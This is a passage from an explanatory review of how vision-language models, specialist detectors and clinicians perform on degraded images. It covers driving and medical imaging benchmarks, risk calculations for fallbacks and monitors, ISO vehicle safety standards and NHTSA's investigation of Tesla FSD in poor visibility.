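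The paper's text gives gains of 10.9% for BEVFormer and 15.6% for DETR3D, but its table shows the reverse. BEVFormer rose from 30.64 to 35.44 (15.7%), and DETR3D rose from 30.76 to 34.12 (10.9%). Repair recovered about a quarter of what each detector had lost.

Nearly all the benefit of repair comes from snow. Across the other five corruptions, BEVFormer gained 0.9 points on average and DETR3D lost 0.4. Repair lowered both detectors' scores on images with a reduced color palette, and Xie and colleagues explain that this corruption destroys information that the repair network can't restore.

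In simulated snow, BEVFormer's mAP fell from 41.6 to 6.2, so it was missing most objects, and a repair network raised it to 33.0. The same kind of software generated the snow for training and testing, so the repair network may have learned to remove that software's snow specifically. Real snow also covers lane markings and sticks to the lens.

The experiment doesn't show that identifying the corruption requires a VLM. InternVL2's accuracy at this task ranged from 17% to 100%, depending on the type of corruption, and a small classifier trained on the six types might do better. Xie and colleagues could have compared the two, and also measured the result when the software always picks the right tool.

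### Radiologists and networks on blurred mammograms

A model whose accuracy drops may still have relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) tested this with specialist networks for breast cancer screening and ten radiologists. All of them judged whether each breast in the same 720 mammography exams contained a malignant lesion.

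The researchers filtered out fine detail at nine levels, from none to severe. Each radiologist saw each exam once, at a randomly chosen level, so nobody could remember a sharper version. The networks judged every exam at every level. This design is much better than that of DriveBench's trial because each level covers the same set of exams and the versions are randomly assigned to radiologists.

It leaves gaps in the radiologists' data, which Makino and colleagues filled with a statistical model. The probability that reader r calls exam n malignant at filter level s is

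σ(b + μ_n + γ_s + ν_r)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term b is the baseline for the type of lesion, μ_n adjusts for the exam, ν_r for the reader's habits, and γ_s is the effect of the filter. If γ_s is −1, for example, the odds of a "malignant" answer fall by a factor of 2.7, which lowers a probability of 80% to about 60%.

The effect of filtering depended on the type of lesion. For microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, filtering made both radiologists and networks worse at telling malignant cases from the rest. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it made the networks worse but had no detectable effect on radiologists. Pooling the two types would have hidden this difference.

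The networks had evidently used fine detail that the radiologists didn't need. Much of it lay outside the areas the radiologists had marked as most suspicious. This detail could be a real sign of cancer that people overlook, or a pattern that happens to accompany cancer in one hospital's images. When Makino and colleagues trained the networks on filtered images, filtering no longer reduced their ability to separate malignant soft tissue lesions from the rest.

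The radiologists' result is less certain than the networks' because each radiologist read only about 80 exams at each level, so a small effect could have been missed. The filter is also more controlled than any image corruption that occurs in a hospital. Makino and colleagues chose it because they could tell exactly what information it removed.

### Outlines and answers have different scores

MedFM-Robust tested both VLMs and specialist networks, but on different tasks. Cui and colleagues tuned its two segmentation networks, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, in several ways and measured the IoU between each network's outline and the correct one. They used skin photographs, colonoscopy images, brain MRI scans, and two glaucoma datasets.

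The table averages their results over the five sets, in percentage points of IoU:

| Network and tuning | Clean IoU | Loss, general corruptions | Loss, medical corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, all weights | 91.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| MedSAM, decoder only | 89.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| MedSAM, LoRA | 83.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| SAM-Med2D, all weights | 89.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| SAM-Med2D, adapter | 88.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
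| SAM-Med2D, decoder only | 86.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| SAM-Med2D, LoRA | 76.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that LoRA, which trains small added layers, loses 4.8 points, nearly twice the 2.5 points lost when all the weights are tuned. This comparison is better evidence about tuning than their VLM results because the network and the task stay the same.

Most of the difference comes from SAM-Med2D, though. Under general corruptions, MedSAM with LoRA lost less than the fully tuned version on three of the five sets. The LoRA versions had the lowest scores on clean images in every set. All the versions used the same learning rate, and LoRA often needs a higher one, so the LoRA versions may have been undertrained.

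GPT-4o-mini lost about 6 points of accuracy on MedFM-Robust's questions, and SAM-Med2D with LoRA lost 5 to 6 points of IoU. These losses are similar in size but may differ in severity. Losing 6 points of accuracy means a net six more wrong answers per 100. Losing 6 points of IoU could mean that the network missed six lesions in 100 completely, or that every outline was slightly too large. For a circular lesion with a radius of 50 pixels, an outline one pixel too wide all the way around has an IoU of (50/51)² ≈ 96%, a loss of 4 points that would rarely change a treatment.

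The baseline for IoU can also be much higher than the 25% for guessing among four options. A user normally draws a box around the target for MedSAM to segment, and for a round lesion, filling in the whole box gives an IoU of π/4, or about 79%. If the test supplied such boxes, much of the score didn't depend on the image.

Comparing answers to the same question would solve this problem. For example, a tester could ask a VLM and a radiologist whether a lesion is wider than 10 mm, and get the network's answer by measuring the outline it draws.

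### Family doctors and AMIE

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) compared primary care doctors with AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot that Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each of 105 invented cases, an actor playing the patient had one text chat with AMIE and one with a doctor. The actor could send skin photos, ECGs or documents such as lab reports. Half of the ECGs and documents were phone photos of a screen.

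Specialists rated the consultations without knowing which ones involved AMIE. When they rated the image quality as low, both AMIE and the doctors were less likely to have the correct diagnosis among their first three. AMIE's drop was significantly smaller, which Saab and colleagues interpret as greater robustness to poor images. They show the sizes of the drops only in a chart.

AMIE may instead have relied more on the conversation. The researchers wrote the cases so that a confident diagnosis needed both the image and the patient's history. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE's accuracy rose considerably when it could ask questions. A chatbot that takes a better history would lose less accuracy when the image is poor, even if it read such images no better than a doctor. Repeating some consultations without the image would help distinguish these explanations.

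The poor images also came from different cases than the good ones, and those cases may have been harder. Harder cases alone can't explain why the doctors' performance fell more than AMIE's, since both faced the same cases. But the specialists rated the images after reading the consultations, so a doctor's struggle with an image could have lowered its quality rating.

The AMIE study is one of the few that count people's invented findings. Specialists found that doctors and AMIE both described things that weren't in the image, at rates that didn't differ significantly. These errors reduced the doctors' diagnostic accuracy more than AMIE's. A VLM's rate of hallucinated findings therefore means little without a rate for doctors on the same images. AMIE could also request another photo in better light, which most corruption tests don't allow.

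### No comparison of all three

None of these studies tests a VLM, a specialist network and people on the same foggy, blurred or noisy images. DriveBench tests VLMs and people on one task and detectors on another, the mammography study has no VLM, and the AMIE study has no specialist network. Lotfinia and colleagues came closest by testing VLMs, image-only classifiers and radiologists on chest X-rays with a black rectangle over the finding. However, the rectangle removes the evidence completely, while blur or noise leaves some of it readable.

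Testers could add a VLM to the mammography design by asking it the same yes-or-no question about each breast at all nine filter levels, and once more with no image. For driving, they could ask whether there is a vehicle in the lane to the left. People and VLMs can answer that directly, and software can work out the detector's answer from its bounding boxes.

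## What would justify deployment?

A benchmark score measures how often a model answers correctly on one set of images. To support a safety claim about how much harm a whole car or hospital system will do in use, a developer also has to know which image corruptions occur and how often, what the system does with the model's answer, how much harm a wrong answer causes, and what happens when an image is too degraded for the model to interpret.

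Other sensors, a monitor or a doctor may catch the mistakes of a VLM that answers without using the image, but developers who make this argument need separate evidence for it. Tesla's driver assistance system, for example, has software that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that, in the crashes investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

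### Which image problems, and how often?

A test is more useful for a safety claim if its corruptions correspond to measurable conditions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the driving model Alpamayo R1 in light fog, set to approximate 500 metres of visibility, and heavy fog, set to approximate 100 metres. A developer can look up how often visibility falls that low on a given route, but not how often conditions reach "severity level three".

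They also propose a formula for assessing risk, in which every 10 units of added noise increase the average path error by about 0.05 m. Combined with a record of how noisy the car's cameras get, the formula would predict the average path error in use. It wouldn't predict crashes, since dirt that hides a road user from the camera can cause collisions while barely changing the average path error.

Benchmarks usually average over corruptions as if all of them were equally common. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions in bad conditions, with invented figures:

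| Condition | Questions | Accuracy, Model A | Accuracy, Model B | Errors, Model A | Errors, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 800 | 90% | 65% | 80 | 280 |
| Glare | 180 | 80% | 70% | 36 | 54 |
| Dense fog | 20 | 40% | 75% | 12 | 5 |
| Average or total | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 128 | 339 |

Models A and B both average 70% accuracy across the corruptions, but B makes more than twice as many errors in deployment because it does badly in rain, the most common condition.

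Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The expected harm is

Σ n_c · e_c · h_c · (1 − r_c)

where n_c is the number of questions in condition c, e_c is the error rate, h_c is the average harm per error, and r_c is the share of errors that the fallback prevents. Suppose an error does 1 unit of harm in rain, 5 in glare and 100 in dense fog, where the car has little time to correct it. Without a fallback, A does 80 + 180 + 1,200 = 1,460 units of harm and B does 280 + 270 + 500 = 1,050, so B is now the safer model.

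If a fallback prevents 90% of the errors in dense fog, A's total falls to 380 and B's to 600, and A is safer again. The totals are equal when the fallback prevents about 59% of these errors. The choice between the models depends on how well the fallback works in fog, which a test of the models alone can't measure.

### Should ignoring the image disqualify a model?

A model that ignores the image can't tell when a case differs from the usual one. For example, if it always answers that the left lane is clear, it is wrong every time a vehicle is there, however high its average accuracy. Its confidence may not fall in those cases, so the car may get no warning.

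Newer models still have this problem. The nine models Gurram and colleagues tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, often reported erased lesions that specialists agreed were no longer visible.

This is a convincing reason not to rely on a model for questions it answers without using the image, but a weaker reason to reject the model for every use. The same model can use the image for one kind of question and not for another, as LLaVA-1.5 did on DriveBench's two sets of driving questions.

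Developers can also reply that the harm from a wrong answer depends on the VLM's job. If the VLM only explains the car's actions to a passenger, a wrong answer can't steer the car, although it might reassure someone who should be paying attention. If the VLM plans the path but a separate detector can trigger the brakes, a missed motorcycle need not cause a crash. In a hospital, a radiologist can correct the VLM's draft report. A blank-image test of the VLM alone doesn't show how often these safeguards would fail.

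A test of the whole system would justify deployment. The tester could replace only the VLM's images with blank or swapped ones and run the car in a closed-loop simulator. If collisions don't increase, the rest of the system compensates for the VLM's bad input, at least in those scenarios. The developer would then have to explain what the VLM contributes to safety.

### When safeguards fail together

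The tester should also degrade all the sensors at once, as real weather can. Suppose a VLM and a separate detector each miss 2% of vehicles in clear weather and 60% in fog, and 5% of driving is in fog. Each misses 4.9% of vehicles overall. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same vehicle 0.049² = 0.24% of the time. But fog affects both, so even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the true figure is

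0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.60² = 1.84%

or nearly eight times as high. A developer who measures each part separately and multiplies the error rates would badly underestimate the risk.

A monitor that detects bad images can give mostly false alarms when bad images are rare. Suppose dense fog occurs in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the monitor catches 90% of foggy minutes but also flags 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it would give 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A less sensitive monitor would give fewer false alarms but miss more fog.

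The monitor also has to be fast. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest watching for changes in the model's explanations, but Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds to process each scenario on an A100, a data-center chip. A car would need an answer in a fraction of that time.

### Can a clinician catch the errors?

A doctor who checks every draft is a strong safeguard against obvious mistakes. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that this safeguard is weaker against plausible ones. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but their paper is research, not agency policy. They define a hallucination as an error plausible enough to mislead the intended user, so an error that would fool a patient may not count as one if the device is meant for radiologists.

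On this view, a model that makes fewer errors can harm more patients. Suppose one model makes 40 serious errors in 1,000 reports and another makes 20. A radiologist might catch 90% of the first model's errors because they are obvious, leaving four, but only 60% of the second model's because they are plausible, leaving eight. Granstedt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mock diagram and don't measure how often it happens, though they cite studies in which clinicians took on a model's biases.

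Their argument also applies to software that repairs a poor image before anyone reads it. In one of their examples, an AI model sharpened a CT image that had been reduced to a quarter of its original resolution. The result looked convincing but contained two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots that weren't in the original. A reader could identify them only by comparing the result with the original. By contrast, the streaks in a conventional CT image made from incomplete measurements were easy to recognize as artifacts. A repaired image may therefore hide the defect that would have made a radiologist ask for another scan.

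Hospitals could test whether radiologists catch the model's errors. Radiologists would read good- and poor-quality X-rays, some with the model's draft report and some without, and a known share of the drafts would contain plausible errors. If the final reports contain more errors with the drafts than without them, the radiologists' review isn't enough to justify using the model, however good its benchmark score is. The test should include realistic time pressure, because a radiologist with 20 minutes per X-ray will catch more errors than one with two minutes.

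### What the standards for cars cover

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address this kind of argument for cars. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera can't pick out a truck against the low sun. A camera that stops working because of an electrical fault falls under an older series, ISO 26262.

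In the standard's terms, the low sun is a "triggering condition" and the failure to see the truck is a "functional insufficiency". ISO gives a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as one example of a cause, and notes that such causes are especially relevant to machine learning. The developer identifies the hazards, sets criteria for acceptable risk, looks for triggering conditions, and evaluates known and unknown dangerous scenarios. Once the cars are on the road, the developer monitors incidents.

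The standard also covers ways to reduce the risk, including restricting what the system may do and handing control to the driver. In fog, a restriction can be necessary even with perfect image recognition. At 110 km/h, a car that takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 113 metres to stop, more than the 100 metres of visibility in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's heavy fog. At 80 km/h, it needs about 69 metres.

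ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. It also covers categories of evidence, testing of AI components and safety measures during operation. It focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

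ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard unless a law or contract makes it binding, and ISO describes it as a general argument framework and guidance. Priyadershi and Frtunikj overstate its force when they write that ISO 21448 and NHTSA's guidelines "mandate" robustness to the conditions in which a system is meant to operate.

ISO's public descriptions of the two documents don't mention blank-image or image-swap tests, but both would fit the approach. ISO 21448 gives injecting potential triggering conditions as an example of testing, and blank or swapped images could serve as controls. ISO has marked both documents for revision, so it may be possible to add these tests. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, early enough for substantial changes.

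### Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver supervises and acts as the fallback. NHTSA's documents don't describe FSD as a VLM, but the case tests a safety argument that a VLM developer might also make, that a monitor will detect the poor image and a person will take over.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. This step typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, but there was no public sign of one by early December.

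FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when visibility had degraded. NHTSA is concerned that both the original software and a later update fail to detect conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warn the driver too late. Tesla's responses to the agency also revealed more crashes in such conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

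Tesla began developing the update in June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the evidence needed to support a claim about a monitor. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which visibility problems it can't recognize. It also requests the number of correct detections, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the warning software. Tesla's answer was due on August 12.

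In several questions, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognize fog after it comes into view, to alert the driver, and to disengage. Suppose a car would crash six seconds after a fog bank comes into view. If the software takes four seconds to recognize the fog and one to alert the driver, the driver has one second left. An accuracy test on single images would still count the fog as detected.

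The warning also has to get the driver's attention. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks what evidence supported the change. The driver's expectations may matter too. NHTSA also asks Tesla to explain public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a company post that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". ISO 21448 treats driver inattention and misunderstanding of what the system is doing as possible hazards, so a developer who follows it can't assume that the driver will be ready.

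The nine crashes don't show how dangerous FSD is in fog compared with a human driver. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more. The 3.2 million figure counts vehicles equipped with FSD, not the miles they drove with it in poor visibility. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which will help, but didn't ask for mileage by weather. To estimate the risk, investigators would need the miles driven with FSD in fog and glare, the crashes on those miles, and the same two figures for people driving without it.
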